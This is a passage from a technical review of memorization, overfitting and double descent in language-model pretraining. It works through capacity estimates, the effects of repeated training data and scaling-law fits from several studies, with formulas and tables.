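Measurements support the argument. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) claimed that one-epoch training does not overfit. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that smoothed training loss matched held-out loss to roughly the sampling error of 0.001 to 0.002. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the best held-out loss was 2.038, lower than the best training loss of 2.279. Overfitting would have the opposite effect, so the held-out text was probably just easier to predict. The same learning rate and batch size gave the lowest loss on both training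 and held-out text.

### How much the data exceed the weights

The storage argument compares the information in the data with the capacity of the model. If a model trains on r tokens per parameter, each token has h unpredictable bits, and each parameter can store c bits, then

information in the data ÷ capacity of the model = r × h ÷ c.

The random-string experiments of Morris and colleagues gave about 3.6 bits for c. The fit by Chudnovsky and colleagues gave a floor of 3.4 bits per token for h, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found 1.69 nats, or about 2.4 bits. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, concluded that the 2022 fit describes the underlying data poorly, so neither number is firm. The calculations below use 2.9 bits for h, about midway between the two estimates.

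Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits. At 2.9 unpredictable bits per token, its training data hold about 4.4 × 10¹³ bits, roughly 1,500 times as much. Even if nine tenths of the tokens were exact copies of the rest, the data would hold about 150 times what the model could store.

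Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best balance between model size and training tokens for a given amount of compute, and tested their answer with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become a standard rule for compute-optimal training. At that ratio, the training data contain about 16 times as much information as the model can store.

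The threshold is where the data exactly fill the model's capacity, at r = c ÷ h, which is about 1.2 tokens per parameter with these values.

Lower estimates of capacity put the threshold further from current practice. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range in the literature as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and Song and Ye's tiny models stored as little as 0.785. A model that stored 2 bits per parameter would reach the threshold at about 0.7 tokens per parameter, and one that stored 0.785 bits would reach it at about 0.3. The table applies the same arithmetic to several models, including three that predate Chinchilla, whose sizes and token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

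| Model or rule | Tokens per parameter | Data ÷ capacity at 3.6 bits | At 2 bits | At 0.785 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG (530 billion parameters) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Gopher (280 billion) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Compute-optimal rule | 20 | 16 | 29 | 74 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1,875 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 6,900 |

A better way of measuring capacity would not overturn this for a compute-optimal model. A weight stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits, so even if every bit were used, the threshold would be about 5.5 tokens per parameter. With 32-bit weights, it would be about 11. The original calculation also assumes favorable conditions for memorization, because it reserves no capacity for general knowledge of the language and uses a capacity that Morris and colleagues reached only after a million training steps.

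Recent models tend to be trained well above the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In 2025, Morris and colleagues wrote that all contemporary language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which would make the data at least 80 times the model's capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the compute-optimal ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget, but developers exceed it because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

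### Whether training text leaves a trace

The one-pass argument concerns the loss on a batch before the model learns from it. The update lowers the loss on that batch, and some of that reduction might last until the end of training. Measuring the loss on the training text again after training would check this.

In membership inference, an attacker measures the finished model's loss on a passage and guesses that the passage was in the training set if the loss is low enough. Morris and colleagues scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing gets about 0.5 in this test. They fitted a formula to the results from their small models and tested its predictions on larger ones.

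One of these models had 1.56 billion parameters. The attack scored 0.96 when the training set had about 19 million sequences and 0.55, close to guessing, when it had 171 million. If the sequences were 64 tokens long, as in the other text experiments, these datasets correspond to about 0.8 and 7 tokens per parameter, on either side of the estimated threshold. At 100 or more tokens per parameter, the formula predicts a score of 0.5, which means the model's loss would not distinguish an average training passage from one it was never trained on.

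### Models that could have stored their data

Gopher and MT-NLG show that the argument from storage capacity is the less important of the two. At 3.6 bits per parameter, both models could have stored all the unpredictable information in their training text, and GPT-3 was only just past the threshold. If capacity alone determined when models overfit, models this close to the threshold should have done badly, but they did not.

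GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG show no obvious sign of a double descent peak. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning, Hoffmann and colleagues list scores of 78.9% for GPT-3, 79.2% for Gopher and 80.2% for MT-NLG. Chinchilla, which is far from the threshold, scored 80.8% with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. The comparison is crude because the models differ in more than their token ratios, and benchmark scores may not reflect changes in test loss. Still, a peak like those in the image experiments should be easy to see.

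The one-pass argument explains the result. Hoffmann and colleagues' data shares imply that Gopher's 300 billion training tokens amounted to less than one pass over every source except Wikipedia. Gopher had enough capacity to memorize its data but was trained on it too few times to do so. Current models' distance from the storage threshold is therefore a second margin of safety, which would matter most if developers began to repeat their data.

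### Smooth curves in scaling studies

Scaling studies offer better evidence than comparisons between finished models, because they train many models in the same way and record the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Test loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, dataset size or compute when neither of the other two was a bottleneck. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

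The default schedule of 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each, made nearly six passes over the full dataset, so these runs were not strictly single-epoch. Kaplan and colleagues still saw no overfitting on the full dataset, except possibly in the largest models. They estimated that a model with a billion parameters needs about 22 billion tokens to keep overfitting within the random variation between runs. This is about 18 times the threshold estimated above, so repeated text can cause measurable overfitting even when a model has room to store only a small fraction of it.

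Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, all on less than one epoch of data, and fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

Both fractions can only shrink as N and D grow, so the formula cannot describe a peak, and the evidence has to come from the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted final loss against model size for nine compute budgets and found a smooth valley each time. With compute fixed, a larger model gets fewer tokens, so models beyond the best size are undertrained. This produces a valley that looks like the textbook U-curve but isn't caused by overfitting. Their largest size, 16 billion parameters, would have had about two tokens per parameter at the largest budget, so the sweep may have come quite close to the threshold.

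*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found double descent when it trained models repeatedly on 100 million tokens. Loss rose at 200 epochs and then fell again. The paper reported these runs in an appendix but removed most of them before fitting its scaling law, because the law assumes that loss never rises with more epochs. The fitted law therefore does not show the double descent.

### Does early stopping explain the missing peak?

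Jeffares and van der Schaar tentatively attribute the smooth curves of Kaplan and Hoffmann to regularization, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as early stopping or stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small batches. They also argue in their 2025 position paper that double descent is an edge case, rarely important in real applications and useful mainly for testing broader theories of deep learning.

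Early stopping is a good explanation for some of Kaplan's experiments. To measure the effect of dataset size, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with about 700 million parameters on subsets of their data and stopped when test loss no longer fell. The study's smallest datasets had about 22 million tokens, which would fill less than 3% of that model's capacity, so it would probably have memorized them with further training. They also used dropout in related runs that varied both model and dataset size. Even with these precautions, their formula fitted poorly at the smallest dataset size, where overfitting began very early.

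Early stopping doesn't explain Hoffmann and colleagues' results so well, because they fixed the length of each run in advance and did not wait for test loss to rise. In their appendix, they compare a single pass to early stopping, since both end before the model has fully fitted its data. But a run that needs early stopping gets worse if it continues on the same text, while a single-pass run should keep improving if it continues on new text.

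Stochastic gradient descent cannot be the whole explanation either, because researchers also find double descent when they train with it or close variants. Morris and colleagues found a clear peak using Adam, one such variant.

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. If dropout were suppressing a peak in test loss, removing it should have made the loss worse. Other forms of regularization, such as weight decay, could still be suppressing a peak.

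Jeffares and van der Schaar want explanations that predict something beyond the case they were made for. To show why, they count the network parameters that are prime after rounding, and find that this number also tracks test performance in a published example of double descent. The one-pass argument does better by this standard because it predicts that overfitting will return when training text repeats, as it did in the runs on 100 million tokens.

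### What can still be memorized

Both arguments concern averages over a whole corpus, and a model can memorize individual passages without changing those averages much. If one token in a thousand belongs to a copy of earlier text, and the model's loss on these tokens is 1 nat lower than on new text, the average training loss falls by 0.001 nats, which is within the sampling error of a typical validation set. Near-duplicates also break the condition behind the one-pass argument, because the weights already depend on an earlier version of the passage.

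Models don't divide their capacity equally among documents. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a simple network trained on a mixture of tasks. In its theory, a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Small networks partly learned a rare task when it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Larger networks kept more of it until it appeared again.

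They found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger models learned rare and complex tasks added to the training text. Although learning a task isn't direct evidence of memorizing a document word for word, the result suggests that a large model can retain rare material even when its corpus is far too big to store. Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues found that the sequences their models still memorized from large datasets tended to contain rare tokens.

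Sources that developers deliberately repeat are the clearest exception. Chinchilla went through its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, although its training is usually described as a single pass. Wikipedia made up about 1% of the 1.4 trillion training tokens, which implies roughly 4 billion distinct tokens. Memorizing them at 2.9 bits each would take only about 5% of Chinchilla's capacity, but 3.4 passes were probably too few to memorize most of Wikipedia.

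## What happens when a small part of the training data is repeated many times?

When a small set of documents is repeated throughout training, a model can become much worse at predicting other text, and the damage is greatest at a moderate number of repeats. The main early evidence comes from Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who mixed repeated documents into otherwise fresh text. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one half its size. They call the pattern double descent, but only some of their runs fit the strict definition.

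### A fixed budget and a repeated pool

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. A fixed share of those tokens, the repeated fraction f, came from a randomly chosen pool of documents shown many times. All the other text appeared once. In the main runs f was 10%, and in other runs it ranged from 3% to 90%. They also varied the size of the model and of the pool, by up to two or three orders of magnitude, and measured test loss on held-out text that contained none of the repeated documents.

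If each document in the pool appears R times and the whole run uses T tokens, then

pool size = f × T ÷ R.

With f at 10%, the model trains on 10 billion tokens from the repeated pool and 90 billion fresh tokens, however often the pool repeats. The pool holds 1 billion tokens at 10 repeats, 100 million at 100 repeats, and 10 million at 1,000 repeats. Raising the repeat count therefore concentrates the same amount of training on fewer documents. Differences in test loss between these runs can't come from differences in compute or in the amount of fresh text.

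The drawback is that the repeat count and the pool size always change together when f is fixed. If damage appears as R rises, the model may be memorizing the documents because they recur often enough or because the pool has become small enough. Runs with different values of f help separate these explanations because they give different pool sizes at the same repeat count.

### The worst repeat count

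With 10% of tokens repeated, showing a large pool a few times did little harm, as did showing a tiny pool very many times. The 800-million-parameter model did worst at about 100 repeats, where its test loss rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained without repetition. The paper's abstract rounds the 340 million to 400 million, half the larger model's size.

Describing the damage as a reduction in effective model size makes a modest change in loss look large. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, dropping to the performance of a model with 340 to 400 million parameters raises the loss by only about 5 to 7%. The comparison is still useful because a developer who wanted to undo that increase through size alone would need a model more than twice as big.

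The damage is also out of proportion to the amount of repeated text. For a model with 800 million parameters, the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that training on 90 billion fresh tokens instead of 100 billion would raise test loss by about 0.01 nats, while halving the model would raise it by about 0.10 nats. By this estimate, the repeated tokens did roughly ten times as much harm as leaving them out would have. The formula was fitted to different data, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

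Hernandez and colleagues compared models of different sizes, each trained on the pool for about 120 epochs, with models trained without repetition. Up to about 100 million parameters, test loss closely followed the usual power law. Larger models had higher test loss than the power law predicts, at the sizes where training loss on the pool approached zero. This overlap links the pattern to earlier work on double descent.

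Developers can use this as a warning sign if they record the loss on repeated documents separately. The overall training loss would be a poor guide because nine tenths of it comes from fresh text.

By the earlier estimates of 2.9 unpredictable bits per token and 3.6 bits of storage per parameter, the pool of 100 million tokens would fill only about a tenth of the capacity of a model with 800 million parameters. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing a medium-sized pool takes up a large fraction of the model's capacity. But if the pool fills only a tenth, it is hard to see how memorizing it could halve the model's effective size, unless the model stores the pool inefficiently or memorization interferes with what it has learned from other text. Hernandez and colleagues also found damage to induction heads, parts of the network that copy earlier patterns in a text, which fits with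 interference.

### When double descent is literal

The clearest double descent appeared when 90% of the training tokens came from the repeated pool. In 800-million-parameter models with repeat counts between about 100 and 10,000, test loss fell early in training, rose in the middle and then fell again. This is epoch-wise double descent in the strict sense, which Nakkiran and colleagues had not recorded in transformers.

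Repetition builds up during a run, which explains why test loss rises partway through. If a run will show each repeated document 1,000 times, the model has trained on it about 100 times after a tenth of the run and about 500 times by the halfway point. Early on, the model still learns something about language in general from each pass over the repeated documents, but later it overfits them.

The second descent is harder to interpret. Even in these runs, a tenth of the tokens, or 10 billion per run, were fresh. Once a model has memorized the repeated pool, most of the remaining training signal comes from the fresh text. Test loss could therefore fall because the model is still learning from that text, even if the memorized solution does not get any better by itself. The Shakespeare models of Fraij and Dauncey had no fresh text and showed no pronounced second descent as they grew. Their experiment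 differs in too many other ways to settle the question, but repeating the Anthropic runs without the fresh tenth would test it directly.

When half the tokens were repeated, test loss reached a long plateau instead of rising. Hernandez and colleagues regard this as a weaker form of the same phenomenon. That seems reasonable, since the plateau also coincided with training loss on the pool approaching zero, and the larger supply of fresh text could have cancelled out the rise. But a plateau has no peak, so it isn't double descent in the strict sense.

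The best-known result comes from the 10% runs, which show a different pattern. Their curve plots the final test loss of many separate models against the repeat count. It starts at the loss of a model trained without repetition, rises to a peak at an intermediate count and then falls, so it has only one descent. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak with compute-optimal budgets.

| Repeated fraction | What varies along the curve | Shape of test loss | Double descent in the strict sense? |
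|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Training time | Falls, rises and falls again | Yes |
| 50% | Training time | Falls, then stays level for a long stretch | No |
| 10% | Repeat count | Rises to a peak, then falls | No |

At a repeated fraction of 90%, test loss rises during training, so anyone watching the run can see the damage. With less repetition, test loss may never rise, and the harm is visible only in comparison with a model trained entirely on fresh text.

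### Python code and fine-tuning

Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on Python code, with half the tokens drawn from a repeated pool. Performance again suffered over a particular range of repeat counts, and that range again depended on model size, though the measurements were noisier. Models trained on repeated prose also did slightly worse on Python than expected from their loss on prose, so some of the harm carried over to a different kind of text.

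The damage survived fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on another dataset, but it was much smaller. After extreme repetition in pretraining, the fine-tuned model performed like one 1.6 times smaller that had been pretrained on unrepeated text. At that ratio, a model with 800 million parameters would perform like one with 500 million.

The paper is inconsistent about how much repeated data had harmed this model before fine-tuning. One passage ties the 1.6-fold loss to pretraining with 50% repeated data, which had cut effective size by a factor of 10. A later section gives 90% repeated data and a factor of 73, and a figure caption also gives 90%. On either account, most of the gap disappeared after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may not have repaired the model, though. With enough new data, two models can end up close together because the new data matter more than what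 each learned before.

Part of the initial damage comes from losing fresh text rather than from memorization. A model that gets 90% of its tokens from a small pool trains on only 10 billion fresh tokens. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, cutting an 800-million-parameter model's data from 100 billion tokens to 10 billion would by itself reduce its effective size by a factor of nearly 6. Cutting the data to 50 billion, as in the 50% runs, would reduce it by a factor of about 1.7. The reductions in the 90% and 50% runs were much larger, at factors of 73 and 10 respectively, so repetition still did considerable harm. The 10% runs give a cleaner measure of that harm because they lose so little fresh text.

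### The boundaries of the harmful region

To describe where the damage occurs, Hernandez and colleagues found the two repeat counts on either side of the peak at which the effect was half its maximum. They fitted each as a power law in the number of parameters N:

E = k × N^a,

where E is the number of times each document in the pool appears. The lower boundary has k = 4.2 × 10⁶ and a = −0.56, and the upper boundary has k = 5.1 × 10⁷ and a = −0.50. The negative exponents mean that bigger models suffer at lower repeat counts. At the upper boundary, for example, quadrupling the parameters halves the repeat count.

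For 800 million parameters, the lower boundary is

4.2 × 10⁶ × (8 × 10⁸)^(−0.56) ≈ 43 repeats,

and the upper boundary is about 1,800. The worst case in the 10% runs, at about 100 repeats, lies between them. The table works out the same formulas for two other sizes. Its pool sizes assume the original budget of 100 billion tokens with 10% repeated.

| Parameters | Harmful repeat counts | Corresponding pool sizes, in tokens | Training tokens per parameter |
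|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 140 to 5,100 | 72 million down to 2 million | 1,000 |
| 800 million | 43 to 1,800 | 230 million down to 5.5 million | 125 |
| 175 billion | 2 to 120 | 4.7 billion down to 82 million | 0.6 |

The fits combine runs with repeated fractions from 3% to 90%, because it took many runs to get a clear trend. The boundaries are therefore approximate for any particular mixture. At a given repeat count, the pool of repeated data is 30 times larger in a run with 90% repeated data than in a run with 3%, but the formulas treat the two alike. The formulas also show only where the damage occurs, not how severe it is. A repeat count inside the region could do very little harm if the repeated fraction is small.

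The exponents are further evidence that storage capacity alone doesn't set the boundaries. If the damage always began when the pool filled a fixed share of the model, doubling the model's size would double the pool at the boundary. With the budget fixed, that would halve the number of repeats, giving an exponent of −1. The fitted exponents are only about half that, so the pools at the boundaries grow much more slowly than the models do.

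### Does the warning apply to very large models?

Taken at face value, the last row of the table implies that text that appears only twice could harm a model the size of GPT-3. Hernandez and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and warned that developers of models such as GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM should take care not to overfit high-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books.

The largest run had about 800 million parameters, so the prediction for 175 billion extends the fitted lines by a factor of more than 200. Moderate errors in the slope would not change the result drastically. If the lower boundary fell with an exponent of −0.46 instead of −0.56 beyond 800 million parameters, it would reach about 3.6 repeats at 175 billion, where the original fit gives 2.1. The greater risk is that the power law stops holding. At about 670 billion parameters, the lower boundary would fall to a single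 appearance, meaning no repetition, so the line must bend or end somewhere.

The fixed token budget is a more serious problem. At 100 billion tokens, an 800-million-parameter model gets 125 tokens per parameter, well above the compute-optimal ratio of 20. A 175-billion-parameter model would get 0.6, about a third of what GPT-3 had. The formulas therefore describe a very large model trained on unusually few tokens. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged that the harmful region would move if each model had trained on a compute-optimal number of tokens.

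The formula is of little use for judging whether repetition harmed a real model such as Chinchilla. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the lower boundary would be about 3.5 repeats, just above the 3.4 passes it made over Wikipedia. But Wikipedia's share of the training tokens was smaller than the lowest repeated fraction in the fits, and Chinchilla's total budget was 14 times larger than that of the Anthropic runs.

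Repeating randomly chosen documents is a good way to isolate the effect of repetition, because they are no better on average than the rest of the corpus and their quality does not offset the harm. But developers usually repeat text because they think it is better than the fresh text it displaces, and in that case the benefit could exceed the harm. Accidental duplicates may be worse than a random pool, for instance if they consist of boilerplate from which a model learns little.

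Hernandez and colleagues did not study regularization either. This gap is important because Nakkiran and colleagues describe double descent as occurring without early stopping or regularization. Early stopping would have limited use with a small repeated pool, since a developer who stops when the pool starts to do harm also gives up the remaining fresh text. Dropout and stronger weight decay are more promising because they could discourage memorization while training continues.

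Some evidence suggests that dropout would not be enough. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) compared models trained on fresh tokens with models trained on about 134 million tokens repeated for 256 epochs. Even with a suitable dropout rate, the models trained on repeated data performed substantially worse. However, the experiment repeated the whole dataset, and the amount of repetition was chosen to make the effect easy to see. The gap would probably be smaller in more typical cases, such as ten passes over a trillion tokens, according to the paper.

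Hernandez and colleagues also judged the models by loss and did not test them on standard language benchmarks. A 5 to 7% higher loss might affect some tasks only slightly and others much more, especially those that depend on copying, which they found was impaired.

*Galactica* (2022), a paper on a family of language models for scientific text, comes closest to a large-scale test. Its largest model had 120 billion parameters and trained on 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes over a curated corpus. The fitted formula predicts that the harmful region for a model of this size starts at 2.6 repeats, so the model should have been inside it. Yet validation loss (test loss measured during training) kept falling for four passes. The model began to overfit only at the start of the fifth, when the developers stopped training. Its scores on a set of general, mostly non-scientific tasks also showed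 no sign of overfitting after four passes.

This finding is compatible with the Anthropic results, although *Galactica* presents it as unexpected in light of them. The Anthropic experiments measured harm by comparison with an equally large model trained on fresh data, and Galactica's developers had no such model trained on 450 billion fresh tokens. A loss that keeps falling can still be higher than it would have been without repetition. The Galactica models were also trained on repeats of their entire corpus instead of a small pool, and with dropout and weight decay. The result is still evidence against the strongest version of the warning, that seeing a text a third or fourth time would make a very large model visibly worse.

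The same paper reports epoch-wise double descent in its models with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Validation loss levelled off or rose for a while and then declined, and the effect grew stronger with each epoch. The cases where the loss rose fit the strict definition of double descent. But the bumps recurred from epoch to epoch, and crossing a single interpolation threshold should produce one main peak, so memorization of the corpus may not be the cause.

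## Does the damage persist in compute-optimal training?

The damage persists, at least in small models. When Chudnovsky and colleagues gave each model a token budget suited to its size, repeating a small pool of documents still raised test loss, and a moderate number of repeats still did the most harm. The increase was only a few percent, but for the largest model, which had 344 million parameters, it was equivalent to wasting about a third of the training compute. The formula for the worst repeat count fails at sizes well below those of the largest current models.

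### Budgets that grow with the model

In the 2022 experiments, every model had the same budget of 100 billion tokens, which is at least 125 tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues instead started from the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter and also tried budgets ranging from 5 to 80.

They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The text came from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They first set aside about 150 million tokens for testing. They then drew the repeated pool and the fresh documents from the rest and shuffled them together for training.

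Repeated data always made up 10% of the training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, of which about 690 million came from the pool of repeated data. The pool therefore held 69 million tokens at 10 repeats and 690,000 at 1,000 repeats. The highest repeat count in the study was 20,000.

The study completed 25 sweeps, each covering all the repeat counts for one model size and budget. The four smallest models have a sweep at each of the five budgets, and the 153-million-parameter model has sweeps at four. The largest model has only one, at 20 tokens per parameter, so there is the least evidence at the size closest to models in use.

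### The height of the peak

The worst run in each sweep had a test loss 1.0 to 4.2% higher than a model with the same size and budget but no repeats. The median increase was 3.1%.

That increase alone doesn't establish a peak, because the loss could rise with repetition and stay high. A stricter test compares the peak with the higher of the losses at the two ends of the sweep, and the peak was 0.7 to 2.7% above it. The loss falls again at extreme repeat counts, though in some sweeps it doesn't return to the baseline. As in the 2022 runs with 10% repeated data, each curve has only one descent.

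Chudnovsky and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure random variation between runs. The worst run in a sweep also tends to be one whose loss was high partly by chance. A single 1% bump would be weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain a peak in all 25 sweeps. The peak's existence is therefore better established than its exact height.

### From a loss gap to wasted compute

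To judge how serious a 3% increase is, Chudnovsky and colleagues asked how much compute a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. They answered with the curve given at the start of this report, which they fitted to the six unrepeated runs at 20 tokens per parameter:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317).

Solving for compute gives the effective compute of a run with test loss L:

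C_eff = (6.647 × 10⁵ ÷ (L − 2.365))^(1 ÷ 0.317).

The compute-equivalent loss is the share of the actual compute C that was wasted:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C_eff ÷ C.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C for the largest model is about 6 × 3.44 × 10⁸ × 6.88 × 10⁹, or 1.42 × 10¹⁹. The curve gives a loss of 2.929 nats at that compute. The reported compute-equivalent loss of 0.33 implies that the worst run had a loss of about 3.005. Subtracting the floor of 2.365 leaves 0.640, and the second formula then gives an effective compute of 9.5 × 10¹⁸, 67% of what the run used.

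The gap of 0.076 nats is 2.6% of the loss, but it is equivalent to losing about a third of the compute. Only 0.564 nats of the loss lie above the floor, and the gap is 13.5% of that. This part of the loss also shrinks slowly as compute grows, so reducing it from 0.640 to 0.564 nats takes about 49% more compute.

The same calculation for the smallest model gives a surprising comparison. The losses of the worst runs in the table are calculated from the reported compute-equivalent losses.

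| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.68 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Compute | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Loss without repeats, from the curve | 4.81 nats | 2.93 nats |
| Part of that loss above the floor | 2.44 nats | 0.56 nats |
| Extra loss in the worst run | 0.17 nats (3.5%) | 0.08 nats (2.6%) |
| Compute-equivalent loss | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The larger model wasted a greater share of its compute, although its loss rose by less than half as much. The curve is flatter at high compute, so each hundredth of a nat takes more compute to recover. A 1% increase in loss is equivalent to losing about 6% of the compute for the smallest model and about 15% for the largest. The rise from 0.19 to 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that repetition disrupts larger models more.

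Some of the waste would occur even if the repeated text did no harm. The pool takes up 10% of the training tokens, so if a model learned nothing from them, the compute-equivalent loss would be about 0.1. That is roughly half of the smallest model's figure and a third of the largest model's. The remainder is damage to what the models learned from fresh text.

### How reliable is the figure of one third?

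The largest model's result depends heavily on the fitted floor, because little of that model's loss lies above it. With the exponent unchanged, lowering the floor by 0.1 nats changes the model's compute-equivalent loss to 0.29, and raising it by the same amount changes it to 0.38. The smallest model's figure changes by only about 0.01 in either case. A full refit would also change the exponent, which would offset part of the effect.

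The curve has three adjustable constants but is fitted to only six unrepeated runs. Its floor is the predicted loss with unlimited compute, yet the largest model has just 344 million parameters and is the only point at that end of the curve. The curve also misses some of the runs by up to 0.015 nats. An error of that size in the 0.076-nat gap could put the compute-equivalent loss anywhere from 0.28 to 0.38. The conference abstract qualifies the figure with "under our fitted no-repetition scaling law".

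The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues offers a rough check, although they fitted it to different text with a different tokenizer. If parameters and tokens shrink together, raising the largest model's loss by 0.076 nats takes a compute cut of about 33%, close to the published figure. For the smallest model, a rise of 0.17 nats takes a cut of about 35%, far more than the published 19%.

The estimate of about a third for the largest model therefore holds up reasonably well, but the growth in waste from small to large models does not, because it depends on how steeply the loss of very small models falls with compute. The training recipe may have affected that slope, since Chudnovsky and colleagues set learning rates by a common rule rather than tuning them for each model size.

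### The worst repeat count

To locate the peak in each sweep, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to the percentage increase in loss, with the repeat count on a logarithmic scale. They then fitted a power law to the peaks from all 25 sweeps, which gives the worst repeat count for a model with N parameters:

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96).

For 344 million parameters, this gives about 150 repeats of a pool of 4.7 million tokens at the standard budget. For 34 million parameters, it gives about 1,360 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens. The bell-shaped curve falls to zero on both sides, but the measured loss sometimes stays above the baseline at high repeat counts, so the fitted peaks may be slightly off.

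The formula has no term for the token budget, and Chudnovsky and colleagues describe the location of the peak as roughly independent of it. With the repeated fraction fixed, a run with four times as many tokens has a pool four times as large at the same repeat count, so the worst repeat count and the worst pool size can't both be roughly independent of the budget. In the formula, the repeat count is the one that stays constant.

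Because the token budget here grows with the model, the formula implies that the most damaging pool grows almost as fast as the square of the model's size. If that pool filled a fixed share of the model's capacity, its repeat count would be the same at every size. Under the fixed token budget of 2022, an exponent close to −1 would have suggested a fixed share. By the earlier storage estimates, the most damaging pool would fill about 0.1% of the smallest model's capacity and about 1% of the largest model's. Both shares are smaller than the 10% estimated for the 2022 model with 800 million parameters, so a shortage of storage is an unlikely cause of the damage.

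Extended to larger models, the formula gives about 7 repeats at 8 billion parameters. At about 60 billion, it gives a single appearance and stops making sense. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against extending the formula this far and treat it as a summary of the models they tested.

The formula may be unreliable well below 60 billion parameters, because N includes the model's input and output vocabulary tables. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, these tables hold 29 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters and about half of the largest model's. Excluding them changes the exponent from −0.96 to about −0.63 and moves the point where R reaches 1 from about 60 billion parameters to about 480 billion. The two ways of counting should give nearly the same answer at that size, because vocabulary tables are a small part of such a large model. The eightfold difference comes from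 the tables' large share of parameters in very small models, not from repetition.

### What changed from the 2022 results

The 2026 study confirms the general pattern of the 2022 study, including that the most harmful number of repeats is lower for larger models. Under the 2022 formulas, the harmful range is about 70 to 2,700 repeats for a model with 344 million parameters and about 250 to 8,700 for one with 34 million. The peaks in the 2026 study fall inside these ranges, at about 150 and 1,360 repeats respectively. The 2022 training budget would have given the larger model 290 tokens per parameter, so the agreement is good evidence that the effect didn't depend on excessively long training.

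Leaving out the vocabulary tables brings the new exponent much closer to the −0.56 and −0.50 that Hernandez and colleagues found for the boundaries of the region. The remaining difference could come from the token budgets, or from the 2022 fits combining runs with repeated fractions from 3% to 90%.

The damage was smaller in the new study. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the median loss increase of 3.1% is equivalent to making the model about 1.5 times smaller, and the largest, 4.2%, to making it about 1.7 times smaller. In the 2022 study, the worst run with 10% repeated data performed like a model less than half its size. The comparison is rough because the studies used different text, tokenizers and model sizes, but the compute-optimal runs clearly did no worse.

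The damage can also be compared with the effect of deleting the repeated text. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, cutting the largest model's data by 10% would raise its loss by about 0.02 nats, so the worst repetition raised loss three to four times as much as deletion would have. For the 2022 model, the ratio was about ten, partly because that model had already trained on so many tokens per parameter that losing a tenth of them would have raised its loss very little.

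The title, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, greatly overstates these results. A model whose loss is 3% too high is somewhat worse, but it still predicts text far better than a much smaller model. Wasting a third of the compute would be a serious expense in a large training run, but that figure comes from the most harmful repeat count, with a tenth of all tokens repeated and every repeated document appearing equally often. The study did not test the mixture found in real corpora, where some duplicates occur far more often than others.

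The abstract also claims that the findings let practitioners "predict which settings waste the most compute" before training. This is reasonable for models within the tested range, but applying it to a model with billions of parameters requires the extrapolation that Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against.

### Tests in larger models

The closest follow-up so far supports the finding that repetition is harmful at compute-optimal budgets. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained five models with 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Half of each budget came from a subset of the data repeated either twice or eight times. They ran each comparison three times, which gives the estimate of random variation that the June study lacks.

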